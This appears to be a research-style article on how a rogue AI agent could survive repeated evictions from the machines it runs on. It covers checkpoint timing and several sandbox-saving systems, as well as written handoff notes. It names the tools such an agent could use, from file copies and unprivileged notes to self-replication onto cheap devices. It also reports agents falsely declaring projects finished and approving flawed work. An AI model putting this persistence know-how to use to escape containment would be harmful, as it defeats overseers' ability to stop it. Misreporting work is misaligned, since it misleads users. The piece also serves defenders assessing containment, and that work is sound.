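If a job needs 8 hours of work, evictions come every 4 hours on average and each causes 10 minutes of downtime, then rW is 2 and the agent is evicted e² − 1, or about 6.4, times on average before it finishes. The expected total time is 26.6 hours. The successful attempt takes 8 hours, downtime takes just over 1, and the remaining 17.6 hours are lost work, or about 2 hours 45 minutes per eviction.

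The time needed to finish the job grows exponentially with the eviction rate. With an eviction every 30 minutes, the same job would take 5.9 million hours, or about 676 years, because the agent would have to wait for a gap between evictions sixteen times as long as the average.

The formula assumes that the chance of eviction stays the same however long the program has been running. If evictions came exactly every 4 hours, an unsaved 8-hour job would never finish, but if they came at random, averaging one every 4 hours, about one attempt in seven would succeed. Real machines follow neither pattern exactly. Bougeret and colleagues cite studies of working clusters in which a processor became less likely to fail the longer it had run, which would favour long jobs. A rogue agent might instead become more likely to be evicted the longer it runs, because each hour of activity gives a defender more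 evidence to notice.

The formula also assumes that nothing can evict the program during its downtime, that a replacement is always available after D hours, and that every attempt needs the same amount of work. The last assumption often fails for agents, as the uneven repeat runs by Zheng and colleagues showed.

### How often to save

Checkpoints divide the job into short pieces, so that an eviction destroys only the current piece. Saving too often wastes time, however, and saving too rarely leaves more work exposed. *Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines* (2009) gives a short derivation of the best interval. If a program saves every T seconds, each save takes C seconds and evictions come every M seconds on average, the fraction of time it loses to saving and repeated work is approximately

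C/T + T/(2M).

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the lost work, because an eviction falls on average halfway between two checkpoints. This average holds for any pattern of evictions, as long as they are independent of the saving schedule. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

T = √(2CM).

Engineers call this the Young-Daly rule. If a save takes 5 seconds and an eviction comes every 4 hours (14,400 seconds), the rule gives an interval between saves of √(2 × 5 × 14,400) = 379 seconds, or about 6.3 minutes. The program then spends 1.3% of its time saving and loses another 1.3% to work destroyed by evictions. The rule leaves out downtime because an eviction causes the same downtime however recently the program saved.

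Engineers have used the rule on much larger jobs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a language model's training run on 504 graphics processors. The run stopped abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours, about once every 56 hours. Each save took 18 to 32 seconds. In the early phases, the engineers saved about a third as often as the rule recommends and lost 2 to 3% of the time to failures. In a later phase they saved every 81.5 minutes, still 1.4 times the best interval, and the total loss fell to 1.82%. The theoretical minimum was 1.72%, so a rough guess at the interval is good enough.

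The rule becomes unreliable when a save takes a large part of the time between evictions. If saving took 5 minutes and evictions came every 10 minutes on average, the rule would give 10 minutes of work between saves. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026) derives an exact equation, which gives about 7 minutes. As evictions become more frequent, the exact interval approaches the average time between them, while the simple rule eventually gives an interval longer than the machine is likely to last.

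An agent can also lose work through its own mistakes. If its harness discovers a mistake only at the next check, the agent has to repeat the whole interval instead of, on average, half of it. The second term becomes T/M, and the best interval shrinks by about 30%, to √(CM). Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a rule of this type for language-model agents and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rule correctly predicted the best interval for every level of checking overhead they tried. An agent that already saves its state whenever it checks its work would get protection from eviction with little extra overhead.

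### The agent and the miner compared

An agent can save checkpoints with almost no delay, because it spends much of its time waiting for the model. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that saves the sandbox during those waits. Suppose the agent in the example saves every 3 minutes with no delay. Its 8-hour job is then split into 160 pieces, and the completion-time formula applies to each piece separately. The total is about 8.4 hours, made up of 8 hours of work, 20 minutes of downtime and 3 minutes of lost work.

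A miner with 8 hours of hashing to do and the same eviction rate is evicted twice on average and loses 10 minutes each time, so it finishes in about 8.3 hours, ignoring the few milliseconds of lost hashing. The agent finishes only about 3 minutes later than the miner.

| Average time between evictions | Downtime | Agent without checkpoints | Agent with a free checkpoint every 3 minutes | Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
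| 4 hours | 10 minutes | 26.6 hours | 8.4 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 5.9 million hours | 11.2 hours | 10.7 hours |
| 4 hours | 2 hours | 38.3 hours | 12.1 hours | 12.0 hours |

The result holds even if saving takes time. With 5-second saves at the interval the Young-Daly rule recommends, the first job in the table would take just under 8.6 hours. Saving every 3 minutes, about twice as often as necessary, would add 4 minutes.

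At one eviction every 30 minutes, the checkpointed agent needs 11.2 hours and the miner 10.7. Evictions lengthen both jobs by more than a quarter, mostly through downtime. The agent repeats only about 25 minutes of work over the whole job.

In the last row of the table, both programs have 2 hours of downtime, but an agent could easily take longer to restart than a miner. If the miner still restarts in 10 minutes while the agent needs 2 hours, the agent takes 12.1 hours and the miner 8.3. Checkpoints have removed nearly all the lost work, so the difference comes from restart time.

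That difference may be close to zero for an agent that uses a hosted model and keeps its state in a durable store, but an agent that runs its own weights takes longer to restart. A defender who wants eviction to hurt agents more than miners would therefore do better to slow the agents' return than to evict them just before they finish a task. Closing an agent's API account would slow its return even if every checkpoint survived.

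### When evictions outpace restarts

We have assumed so far that the new machine can start work as soon as the downtime ends. In practice, part of the restart often happens on the new machine, and another eviction can interrupt it. Bougeret and colleagues call this part "recovery" and allow for failures during it. Here D is only the wait for a machine, and R is the time the program then needs to load.

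Loading behaves like a job without checkpoints, because a new machine starts with an empty disk. The completion-time formula applies to it, with R in place of W. The average time from an eviction until the program is working again is

D + (1/r + D)(e^(rR) − 1).

If evictions come every 30 minutes on average and each new machine takes 10 minutes to get, reloading would barely delay an agent with 54 gigabytes of weights and a 10-gigabit connection. It needs about 54 seconds to download and load the weights, so it would be working again after 11 minutes on average. An agent that runs GLM-5.3 and downloads its 750 gigabytes over a 1-gigabit connection needs more than 100 minutes. It would take almost 20 hours on average to get working again, and would then lose the machine about half an hour later. Its 8-hour job would take at least 325 hours, even with perfect checkpoints.

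If evictions came every 10 minutes, that agent would need more than a year on average to finish loading once, so eviction alone would be enough to stop it. A miner that builds its table in 21 seconds would still be running about half the time and would spend most of the rest in the 10-minute wait.

Very long commands create the same problem for agents with small weights, because some systems can only save between actions. DeltaBox, for example, starts a checkpoint once the agent finishes an action. Most actions are quick, but the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected include tool calls that lasted for hours. Calls longer than a minute were only 4% of the total but took up 85% of the tool time. A one-hour command that the agent can't save partway through would take 4.3 hours on average with an eviction every 30 minutes, and 134 hours with one every 10 minutes. An agent that expected evictions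 could split some, but not all, of these commands into shorter ones.

### How long agents work in practice

The 8-hour job is a useful example only if agents work for roughly that long. The best-known figures about agents and time are METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long a human expert needs to do them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it has a predicted 50% chance of completing. METR explicitly warns against reading this as the time an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code with fewer attempts and look up less. METR doesn't publish their exact running times, which vary with the provider and the harness.

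A model with an 8-hour horizon might therefore finish such a task in two hours or less. The loss from eviction depends on those two hours, because the agent can be evicted only while it is running. It is easy to confuse the horizon with the running time, and OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* uses METR's horizons to frame its account of a single long session.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) directly measures how long Claude Code works before it stops, whether because it has finished, has a question or the user has interrupted it. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models available at the time, was nearly 5 hours. Anthropic points out that the two figures aren't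 comparable, since METR measures task difficulty with no human intervening.

The 4,265 sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged lasted a median of 5 minutes and an average of 8.2 hours, and one in a hundred lasted more than 206 hours. But the agents spent 92% of total session time waiting for people. In an average session, the model generated text for 16 minutes and the tools ran for about 24 minutes, so the agent worked for about 40 minutes. Evicting an agent while it waits for a person destroys no work in progress if its context and files are already in durable storage.

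These developers used the agents for their own research, so other users may have different habits. If evictions came every 4 hours and each caused 10 minutes of downtime, a session with the average 40 minutes of work would take 45 minutes without checkpoints. Sessions as demanding as the 8-hour example are rare, but they exist. In the top 1% of sessions for tool use, the tools alone ran for 6.9 hours or more.

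A rogue agent would have no user to wait for, so it could do far more work per day than these sessions suggest. Some existing agents already get most of their input from software. *TraceDance* (2026) found that people wrote 75% of the messages that Claude Code received as user input, but only 31% of those received by OpenClaw, another agent. The harness generated the rest, including system reminders and scheduled prompts that start the agent without a request from anyone. But OpenClaw's sessions were shorter, averaging 22 tool calls compared with 52 for Claude Code.

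Other recent figures describe large amounts of agent work without showing how long one agent ran. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that, by May 2026, about a quarter of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than 8 hours. A language model made these estimates, which are in human time, like METR's. OpenAI also reports that the heaviest 1% of users inside the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. They must have run several agents in parallel, so evicting one would have left the others running.

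Benchmarks now include longer jobs, too. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 long software tasks, and attempts used an average of 27.2 million tokens and a maximum of 877 million. The sessions in TraceLab used about 13 million tokens each, including context that the model read repeatedly. If the two studies count tokens in the same way and the agents worked at similar speeds, an average attempt would have taken about an hour and a half and the longest almost two days. This is only a rough guess, because token counts are a poor measure of time.

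*Running a Codex Agent for 42h*, one developer's undated account, describes several Codex agents moving a software project to a new architecture. Most of the 42 hours went into 18 stages. Each stage had to end with working code that passed every test, which the agents then saved as a commit, a permanent record of the project's files. With an eviction every 4 hours on average and 10 minutes of downtime after each, the job would take about 17 years if no work were saved along the way. If the 18 commits had divided the work evenly and the agents could have resumed from each one, it would have taken about 59 hours. The agents would still have lost far more work than necessary, because more than two hours passed between commits.

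## How can an agent's machine be saved and restored?

The calculations so far assumed that a checkpoint holds everything an agent needs to continue, but many systems save less. A checkpoint can cover the conversation alone, the conversation and the files, those plus the running programs, or the whole virtual machine. An agent that is restored with too little of its state may do worse than one that starts over.

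### Four levels of checkpoint

The costs in this table come from measurements by Wu and colleagues and from *DeltaBox*.

| What the checkpoint covers | What the restored agent still lacks | Time for one save |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Files, installed packages, running programs | Close to zero |
| Conversation and files | Running programs and whatever they held in memory | 12 to 22 milliseconds with a suitable file system, up to 10 seconds by copying folders |
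| Conversation, files and processes | Connections to other machines | Up to about a second, or 47 seconds on an overloaded server |
| Whole virtual machine | Connections to other machines | 0.6 to 1.3 seconds |

According to Wu and colleagues, most hosted agent platforms save only the conversation by default. This takes almost no storage, because even a long session is less than a megabyte of text. But after an eviction, the text describes a machine that no longer exists, so the agent's next command may fail because the new sandbox lacks something the agent installed earlier.

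A file system such as ZFS can also save the files quickly, because it takes a snapshot without copying any data. It leaves the existing blocks unchanged and writes later changes elsewhere. Wu and colleagues found that a snapshot took no more than 22 milliseconds, even after a program had modified 100 megabytes or created a thousand files. The snapshot doesn't include running programs or anything they held in memory.

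Engineers usually save running programs with CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), a Linux tool that freezes a group of processes and writes their memory and other state to disk. How long this takes depends on how much memory the programs use and how many are saved at once. Wu and colleagues needed 1.3 seconds to save 16 programs of 128 megabytes each at once, and 47 seconds to save 64 programs of a gigabyte each.

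CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* explains that, by default, the tool can save a group of processes only if the group has no outside connections. CRIU's *Advanced usage* also warns against letting a program keep running after a save. If the program then deletes a file it had been using, the saved copy won't start because CRIU can't reopen the file. An agent has to keep running after each save, so each checkpoint of its processes needs a matching copy of its files.

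At the highest level, the software that runs a virtual machine pauses it and saves its memory, including the operating system. This works whatever programs the machine is running, but it also saves a lot of data unrelated to the agent. *DeltaBox* tested two sandbox products that work this way, E2B and CubeSandbox. Saving took 1.07 and 0.84 seconds on average, even though both products recorded only changes since the last save. Restoring took 0.42 and 0.64 seconds, and more than half of that was spent waiting for the agent inside the restored machine to respond.

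### What happens when recovery is incomplete

Wu and colleagues measured how much the levels that save less leave out, using Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks that includes programming, system administration and data analysis. They randomly chose 50 tasks that an agent running the iFlow-ROME model had already solved without interruption. They then caused one failure at a random point in each task and tried three ways to recover. One set of runs replayed the agent's recorded actions exactly, and the other used a live model that could respond to the machine's state after the failure.

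When only the conversation was restored, the agent solved 6% of tasks in replay and 28% with the live model. Unlike a replay, the live model can notice that a file is missing and sometimes rebuild what was lost.

Restoring the files too raised the replay result to 48%, but the live model still solved only 34%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the live agent noticed something was missing, and that its attempts to fix it took the machine further from the state the task required. With only 50 tasks, the difference between 28% and 34% is three tasks and could easily be chance. The drop from 48% to 34% is seven tasks, which is also weak evidence that live repairs do harm.

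Restarting from the beginning solved every task in both sets of runs, but it raised the median time by a factor of 1.81 in replay and 1.55 with the live model. A failure at a random point wastes half the job on average, so it should raise the time by a factor of about 1.5, plus the time needed to set up the sandbox again. On these tasks, which mostly took minutes, an agent with a partly restored machine would have done better to discard everything and start over. Restarting is a much worse option on an 8-hour job with frequent evictions, because the expected time grows exponentially with the eviction rate.

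### How Crab decides what to save

Saving the files and processes after every turn would avoid these failures, but it can overload a server that many agents share. In the Terminal-Bench recordings, the median turn lasted 3.34 seconds, and a server with 100 sandboxes would receive a median of 17 checkpoint requests per second. Wu and colleagues built Crab to save only when a turn has changed something that recovery needs.

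The agent's commands are a poor guide to what has changed. About 60% of tool calls in the recordings were shell commands, and a command that runs a Python script might edit a hundred files, start a server or just print a number. Of 12,483 shell commands, only 5.3% contained the symbol that sends output to a file, and 1% explicitly started a program in the background. Crab therefore ignores the wording of commands and monitors their effects on the operating system. It runs on the host, the machine that contains the sandboxes, and works in four steps:

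1. The agent sends its next request to the model, which means that its last action has finished. Crab passes the request on and treats this moment as the end of the turn.
2. While the model is generating its answer, Crab checks for lasting changes since the last checkpoint. Small monitoring programs in the Linux kernel record which files the sandbox has created, written, renamed or deleted. The kernel also keeps track of which processes have started or ended and which parts of memory they have written to.
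3. If nothing relevant has changed, Crab saves nothing. Otherwise it saves the files, the processes or both, using ZFS for files and CRIU for processes.
4. If the model's answer arrives before the save is complete, Crab holds the answer back until it is. It also moves that save ahead of others whose agents are still waiting for the model.

A restore combines the newest copy of the files with the newest copy of the processes, even if they come from different turns. This works because Crab would have copied either one again if it had changed in between.

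Some harnesses, such as Claude Code, run inside the sandbox, and their memory changes on every turn. Crab ignores those changes, since otherwise it would have to save the processes every turn. As a result, a restored harness may be several turns behind the restored files. If it continued from there, it might repeat a command that adds a line to a file, and the line would appear twice. Crab avoids this by keeping a record of the model's earlier answers. Until the harness catches up, Crab answers its repeated requests from the record and doesn't run the old actions again.

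If a crash interrupts a command in a sandbox whose harness runs elsewhere, Crab issues the command again after the restore. Repeating it is safe inside the sandbox, because the files and processes are back to how they were before it ran, but the first attempt may already have sent an email or made a payment.

### How well Crab works

For the main evaluation, Wu and colleagues recorded 100 successful tasks for each of three agents. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and the iFlow agent with iFlow-ROME worked on Terminal-Bench. SWE-agent fixed bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software. Wu and colleagues then replayed each task with one crash at a random point.

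| | Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | iFlow on Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after restoring the conversation | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Correct after restoring conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Correct with Crab | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Turns that needed no checkpoint | 87% | 70% | 75% |
| Turns that needed only the files | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Turns that needed files and processes | 8% | 5% | Almost none |

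Across all three agents, 82% of turns needed no checkpoint. The average iFlow task had about 21 turns, and only one changed a process that recovery needed, but 58% of the tasks failed without that process. An agent may start a server once and rely on it for the rest of the job, so losing the server can break every later turn.

The result was very different on SWE-bench, where restoring the conversation and files was enough every time, because agents are scored mainly on their final changes to the code, which are in files. Whether an agent needs process checkpoints therefore depends heavily on its work, and an agent that mostly edits code can do without them.

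With Crab, tasks that crashed finished within 1.9% of the time they took with no crash and no checkpoints. With 96 sandboxes on one server, a typical Claude Code task took 126 seconds undisturbed, 127 seconds with a crash and Crab, and 201 seconds when the agent had to restart from the beginning. Saving everything after every turn took 476 seconds, because the sandboxes were competing for the same disks. With only 16 sandboxes, saving everything took 107 seconds, the same as an undisturbed run. Crab's selectivity matters mainly to companies that pack many agents onto each server. A single agent with a machine to itself could save everything every turn with little slowdown.

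At least half of the Terminal-Bench tasks never had to wait for a checkpoint, even with 96 sandboxes. When saving delays the agent so little, it can save after every turn that changes something, which makes the Young-Daly rule for spacing checkpoints much less important.

The results are strong, but they cover recorded tasks that the agents had already solved. Wu and colleagues also checked Crab's monitoring against 2,063 turns from the iFlow agent, which they had labelled by hand. The monitoring missed no changes and reported a few that did not matter. Other agents may use the system in ways that it handles less well.

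The crashes also destroyed only the sandbox, while the host, Crab and Crab's records survived. A separate test comes closer to an eviction. Each task was preempted between one and five times, with 60 seconds' notice each time. Wu and colleagues kept the sandboxes' data on network storage, and Crab saved each sandbox and restored it on a replacement machine. The save and restore together took a median of 0.71 seconds, and the median task took at most 3% longer than without preemptions. The 0.71 seconds does not include finding the replacement machine, which delays the task unless the machine is ready before the notice runs out.

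### Saving only the changes

Crab makes fewer checkpoints, whereas DeltaBox uses fewer resources for each one by storing only the difference from the previous checkpoint. It does this because an average step in DeltaBox's test tasks changed about 12% of the agent's process memory and 0.005% of its files.

DeltaBox stores files in a stack of layers. Only the top layer can be changed, and the agent sees all the layers combined as one disk. To make a checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. To restore a checkpoint, it switches back to that checkpoint's stack, which takes about a fifth of a millisecond however far back the checkpoint is.

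To capture a running process's memory at each checkpoint, DeltaBox duplicates the process, which Linux can do almost instantly, and freezes the duplicate. The duplicate shares the original's memory, and Linux copies a part of it only when one of the two processes changes that part. To restore, DeltaBox duplicates the frozen process and lets the new one run. It also writes a CRIU copy to disk in the background, in case the frozen process has to be removed to free memory.

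DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds to make a checkpoint, and does all of this work while the agent is waiting for the model. It restores from a frozen process in 1.86 milliseconds and from the CRIU copy in 9.29 milliseconds. In the same tests, E2B took 425 milliseconds on average to restore, about 230 times as long as DeltaBox's faster method.

This speed helps agents that try several approaches to a problem and keep returning to an earlier state. It is less relevant to eviction, because the frozen process is in the memory of the same virtual machine and disappears with it. The CRIU copy can survive if it is in outside storage, but DeltaBox read the copy from the machine it was already using and let the program resume before all of its memory had loaded. An evicted agent would have to transfer the copy first. For a harness that uses 185 megabytes, that would take about 1.5 seconds over a 1-gigabit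 connection, which is still short compared with the wait for a new machine.

### Discarding the sandbox between actions

TenonAgent, which Zhang and colleagues built, saves an idle sandbox's files but not its process memory, then destroys the sandbox. When the agent needs a sandbox again, TenonAgent builds a new one from the standard image and puts the saved files back.

It does this only between actions, when later actions need only the saved files from the old sandbox. Each action must run as a new process, and that process and any others it started must have ended. Fixed rules check these conditions, so the decision doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

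TenonAgent orders its steps to protect the agent from losing anything. It first blocks new actions and checks the conditions. It then copies the files to durable storage and writes a record of which files and which image belong together. It destroys the sandbox only after it has stored that record. If any earlier step fails, the sandbox stays. If rebuilding fails later, the agent has to wait while TenonAgent tries again, because continuing with only some of the files could do more damage.

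An agent facing eviction can't choose to keep its sandbox. In Zhang and colleagues' live software tasks, 6.6% of the pauses between actions failed the test, or about 130 in an average run of 1,950 actions. TenonAgent kept the sandbox at those points, but an eviction would have destroyed something the agent still needed. Evictions can also come in the middle of an action. The 93.4% pass rate is therefore better evidence that software agents rarely depend on running programs than that they can be evicted safely.

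### Checkpoints in everyday use

People who run agents are starting to get similar tools. METR, whose evaluations can last several days, has added checkpoints to Hawk, its software for running them. METR's *Checkpointing & resume* describes how Hawk saves the conversation and the evaluation's progress to Amazon's cloud storage, every ten minutes by default. After a crash, an unfinished task continues from its last checkpoint. A crash would therefore erase about five minutes of work on average, or more if the agent was in a long turn, because Hawk saves only between turns.

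This protection is off by default, and most agents don't yet support it. When it is on, Hawk saves files from the sandbox only if someone has listed the folders to include, and it doesn't save running programs. Without that list, a resumed agent would have the conversation but none of its files, which was the weakest form of recovery in Wu and colleagues' tests. Hawk also needs full administrator rights inside the sandbox to copy files. METR warns that checkpointing can fail silently and advises users to test it on a short run first.

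Google offers a more complete save, called a pod snapshot, for programs on its Kubernetes service. Kubernetes runs containers across many machines, and a pod is a group of containers it manages together. TechInformed's *Google launches Agent Sandbox for secure AI agents on Kubernetes* (2025) reported that pod snapshots were in limited preview when Google promoted them at a 2025 conference. Google Cloud's *Save and restore Agent Sandbox on GKE environments with Pod snapshots* now lists long-running agents among the uses, because a customer can pause an agent's sandbox and move it to another machine without losing progress.

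According to Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots*, a snapshot includes the pod's memory, running programs and local files, but not separately attached storage. When the pod resumes, its connections to other machines close and it has a new network address. Its owner must also create new encryption keys and certificates. GKE takes a snapshot when a person requests one or, once in the program's life, when the program signals that it is ready. An agent that crashes can therefore lose everything since the last snapshot.

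A full snapshot can be restored only on a machine of the same series, with matching versions of the sandbox software and any graphics driver. Another mode saves only the files, and those snapshots can move to a different type of machine because no program has to resume mid-task.

Pod snapshots can also save the contents of graphics memory, including a model's weights. The supported machines have either one large graphics processor with up to 80 gigabytes of memory, or one or more smaller L4 processors. The 54-gigabyte model from the self-replication experiment would fit on the largest, but GLM-5.3 would not fit on any. NVIDIA's *Snapshot* describes an experimental tool that does something similar for model servers. Engineers start a server once, save it when it is ready, and use the copy to start others quickly.

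Open-source support for saving and restoring an agent's machine is still limited. Agent Sandbox's *Snapshots* shows how a short Python program can suspend a sandbox and resume it later with its memory and files intact, but this works only on Google's service, and the project's Go library doesn't support it.

### What a rogue agent could use

All of these systems are designed for people who control the machines their agents run on. Crab has to monitor the host's kernel, and NVIDIA's tool needs similarly broad privileges. A customer who rents an entire virtual machine may have enough control, since Wu and colleagues ran Crab on an instance rented from Amazon. DeltaBox changes only the operating system inside the virtual machine, not the provider's software. But an agent confined to a container on someone else's server usually can't monitor the kernel or change the operating system, and neither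 can an intruder with an ordinary user account.

Saving a whole virtual machine is even harder, because the software that does it runs underneath the machine, where programs inside the machine can't reach it. Google's snapshots require a customer account, a storage folder and permission to write to that folder, so cutting off the account also cuts off the snapshots.

Saving files is much easier than saving a running program. Any program can copy the files it is allowed to read, and the copies will open on almost any other computer. A copy of a running program can resume on fewer machines, as Google's matching rules show. A rogue agent that has to take whatever machine it can find would often be unable to use such a copy, even if it had managed to make one.

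The agents that face the most hostile evictions may therefore have only the conversation and files to restore from. In Wu and colleagues' replays, these were enough for every SWE-bench task but for only 28 to 42% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. An intruder that writes code would lose little more than its current action, while one that depends on several running servers might have to set them up again after every eviction.

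A capable agent could probably do some of that rebuilding itself. The only live test of recovery used iFlow-ROME, and Wu and colleagues did not repeat it with Claude Opus 4.6. A stronger model might work out which servers were missing and restart them from the commands in its conversation, which would make process checkpoints less valuable. But it could also make the same mistake as iFlow-ROME and damage a nearly intact machine.

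## Can written notes carry an agent's work to a new instance?

A new instance can continue from the old one's conversation only if a copy has survived, and a long job can produce more text than a model can read at once. Many agents therefore do their own state externalization by writing notes for the next instance. Crab and DeltaBox copy files and memory without regard to their meaning, whereas an agent writing notes has to decide what its successor will need. But saving notes requires no special privileges, so even an intruder on someone else's server could do it.

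Software agents typically use several kinds of written record. A progress file records what each session did. A task list shows what the job requires and which parts are finished. A code repository holds every committed version of the project with a short message about each change, so a new instance can see how the code developed and go back to a version that worked. Memory files hold facts useful for more than one job, such as a user's preferences or a command that works on a particular system. The harness either puts these records into the new instance's context or instructs it to read them first.

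Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and one file in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. He thinks most of what Google and Anthropic have added makes the same pattern recoverable, secure and easy to monitor at scale.

### Compaction

Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. METR's 2023 harness stayed within this limit by dropping the agent's earliest actions. Many newer harnesses use compaction instead. When the window is nearly full, the model summarises the earlier conversation, the harness replaces it with the summary, and the session continues. The harness may keep the original text on disk, but that text is no longer in the model's context window.

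Suppose a model has a window of 200,000 tokens, its work adds 50,000 tokens an hour, and each summary takes 10,000. The window fills after 4 hours and then every 3.8 hours. An 8-hour job goes through two compactions and a 40-hour job through ten, which is about as often as the agent in the earlier examples lost its machine. A model that can finish such a job can already work from a summary of events that are no longer in its window.

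Eviction is harder to recover from than compaction. The model writes a compaction summary with the whole conversation still available, but a sudden eviction gives it no chance to write anything, so the new instance has only the notes the old one had already made. Eviction also usually destroys the sandbox, which compaction leaves untouched.

A log in outside storage removes the first of these problems, because the new instance can load the latest summary and everything that followed it, the same text its predecessor was working from. Notes become essential when there is no such log, or when the harness is designed to start each session with an empty context.

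### A harness for many sessions

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a design of the second kind. It compares the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. InfoQ (2026) quotes the developer Artem Bredikhin on the same problem: "every new context window is amnesia".

An outside summary of Anthropic's post, also called *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists three failures that the design was meant to fix:

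- An agent tried to build everything at once, ran out of context halfway through a feature, and left broken code with no explanation.
- A later instance saw how much code already existed and wrongly declared the whole project finished.
- Agents marked features as complete without checking that they worked from end to end.

Anthropic's solution begins with an initializer agent, which has its own prompt and runs only in the first session. One test project was a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. According to Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer*, the initializer listed more than 200 specific features for it, marked every one as failing, and wrote no real code. AI Engineer (2026) adds that it left a progress file, a repository and a script for starting the application. The feature list was in JSON because Anthropic's models were less likely to overwrite it in that format.

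Every later session runs a coding agent, which works through roughly the same cycle:

1. It reads the progress file and the repository's history to find out where the project stands.
2. It runs the start-up script, so that it begins with a working application.
3. It chooses a feature that is still marked as failing, builds it and tests it.
4. It commits the code, updates the feature's status and adds to the progress file for the next session.

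A new instance can no longer mistake a half-built application for a finished one, because the list shows how many features still fail. The agent also works on one feature at a time, so a session that ends abruptly leaves only a small piece of unfinished code.

Anthropic designed this setup for sessions that end because the context is full, but it would also limit the damage from eviction. If 40 hours of work were split evenly across 200 features, the agent would commit every 12 minutes, and an eviction at a random time would destroy 6 minutes of work on average. The loss would be that small only if the agent also copied each commit to another machine. The start-up script helps restore running programs, which a saved conversation can't do, although a new machine would first need the right packages.

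### Continuing or starting again from notes

Losing the context can improve an agent's work. In a later account of its harness design, Anthropic compares compaction with a context reset, which clears the context and starts a new agent from a handoff file with its predecessor's state and next steps. Models tend to lose coherence as the context window fills. Some also wrap up their work too early as they approach what they take to be the limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety".

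Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that compaction alone could not keep it working well on long tasks, because compaction shortened the history but left the model in the same session. Resets fixed the problem, but they made the harness more complicated, used extra tokens and added some delay. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the tendency, so the engineer who wrote the account dropped resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction.

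So for one model, a new instance with a handoff file did better than the old instance with a summary, and for its successor the reset was no longer worth doing. This is one company's experience building harnesses for its own models, which is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. It also makes notes look more effective than they would be after a real eviction, because the agent wrote its handoff file at a planned moment, with everything it knew still in its context, and the next agent found the sandbox as the last one had left it.

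In the same account, the engineer asked three agents using Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro video games. The first expanded his one-sentence request into 16 features, spread over ten stages. Before each stage, the second agent, which wrote the code, and the third, which tested it, agreed in writing on criteria for judging the stage finished. The third stage alone had 27 criteria. The agents communicated through files, so a replacement for the coder or the tester could have read what the other expected. If the stages were equally long and a new team could start from the last finished one, an eviction at a random time would lose half a stage of work on average, or a twentieth of the job.

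When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer also removed the stages and moved the testing to the end of the run, because the new model could organise the work itself. That makes sense if nobody is going to take the machine away, but the job's full state had also been written out regularly at those stages. Without them, an agent has to recover from whatever its commits and latest summary contain. Better models need less structure to finish an uninterrupted job, so their developers may leave them less prepared for an eviction.

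### What notes leave out

Agents tend to write down what they did and leave out why. Suppose an agent building a booking system tries a fast database library, finds that it corrupts dates before 1970, and switches to a slower one. Its progress file has the entry "database working, all tests pass". A new instance asked to speed up the system will see a slow library and replace it with the fast one. The reason for the choice was in the first agent's context, and the commit contains only the result.

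Failed approaches are just as easy to lose. An agent that spends 20 minutes on each of three approaches before a fourth succeeds may record only the fourth. If the fourth later breaks, the next instance could spend an hour repeating the failures. A complete log would include them, but finding them in hundreds of thousands of tokens takes time, and the new instance has no indication that it should look.

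An agent's doubts may disappear before it writes any notes. Anthropic found that agents asked to judge their own work tended to praise it confidently even when it was plainly mediocre. Giving the job to a separate testing agent did not fix this at first. That agent would find a real problem, talk itself into deciding that it was unimportant, and approve the work. A new instance that read "approved" in the notes could not tell that the testing agent had had doubts.

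In one comparison, the engineer gave the game-maker request to a single agent. The program looked reasonable when he opened it, but the game did not work because the characters on the screen ignored the controls. He had to search the code to find the fault. An agent that inherited this project with a note calling it complete would probably have built the next feature on top of a broken one.

The best protection against misleading notes is a test that the next instance can run. It doesn't have to trust a note that a login page works if it can open the page and log in. This makes the feature list more useful than the diary, and it makes software work unusually easy to hand over. An agent that has spent a week negotiating with a supplier can write down the last offer, but its successor can't test whether the supplier was bluffing.

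### Notes passed down through five generations

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, measured how much notes can help. The two Anthropic researchers wanted to know whether small models could copy themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices such as Android TV boxes. One necessary step is to get inference running, that is, to install a model on a device and make it produce text. This is difficult on unfamiliar hardware because each type of processor may need different software and settings. Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, did this on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried.

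The researchers also tested whether notes from earlier attempts helped, by having instances of Qwen3.5-9B attempt the set-up one after another and letting each generation read its predecessors' notes. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, gives the improved rate as 61% to 84%, so the widely reported 84% is the top of that range.

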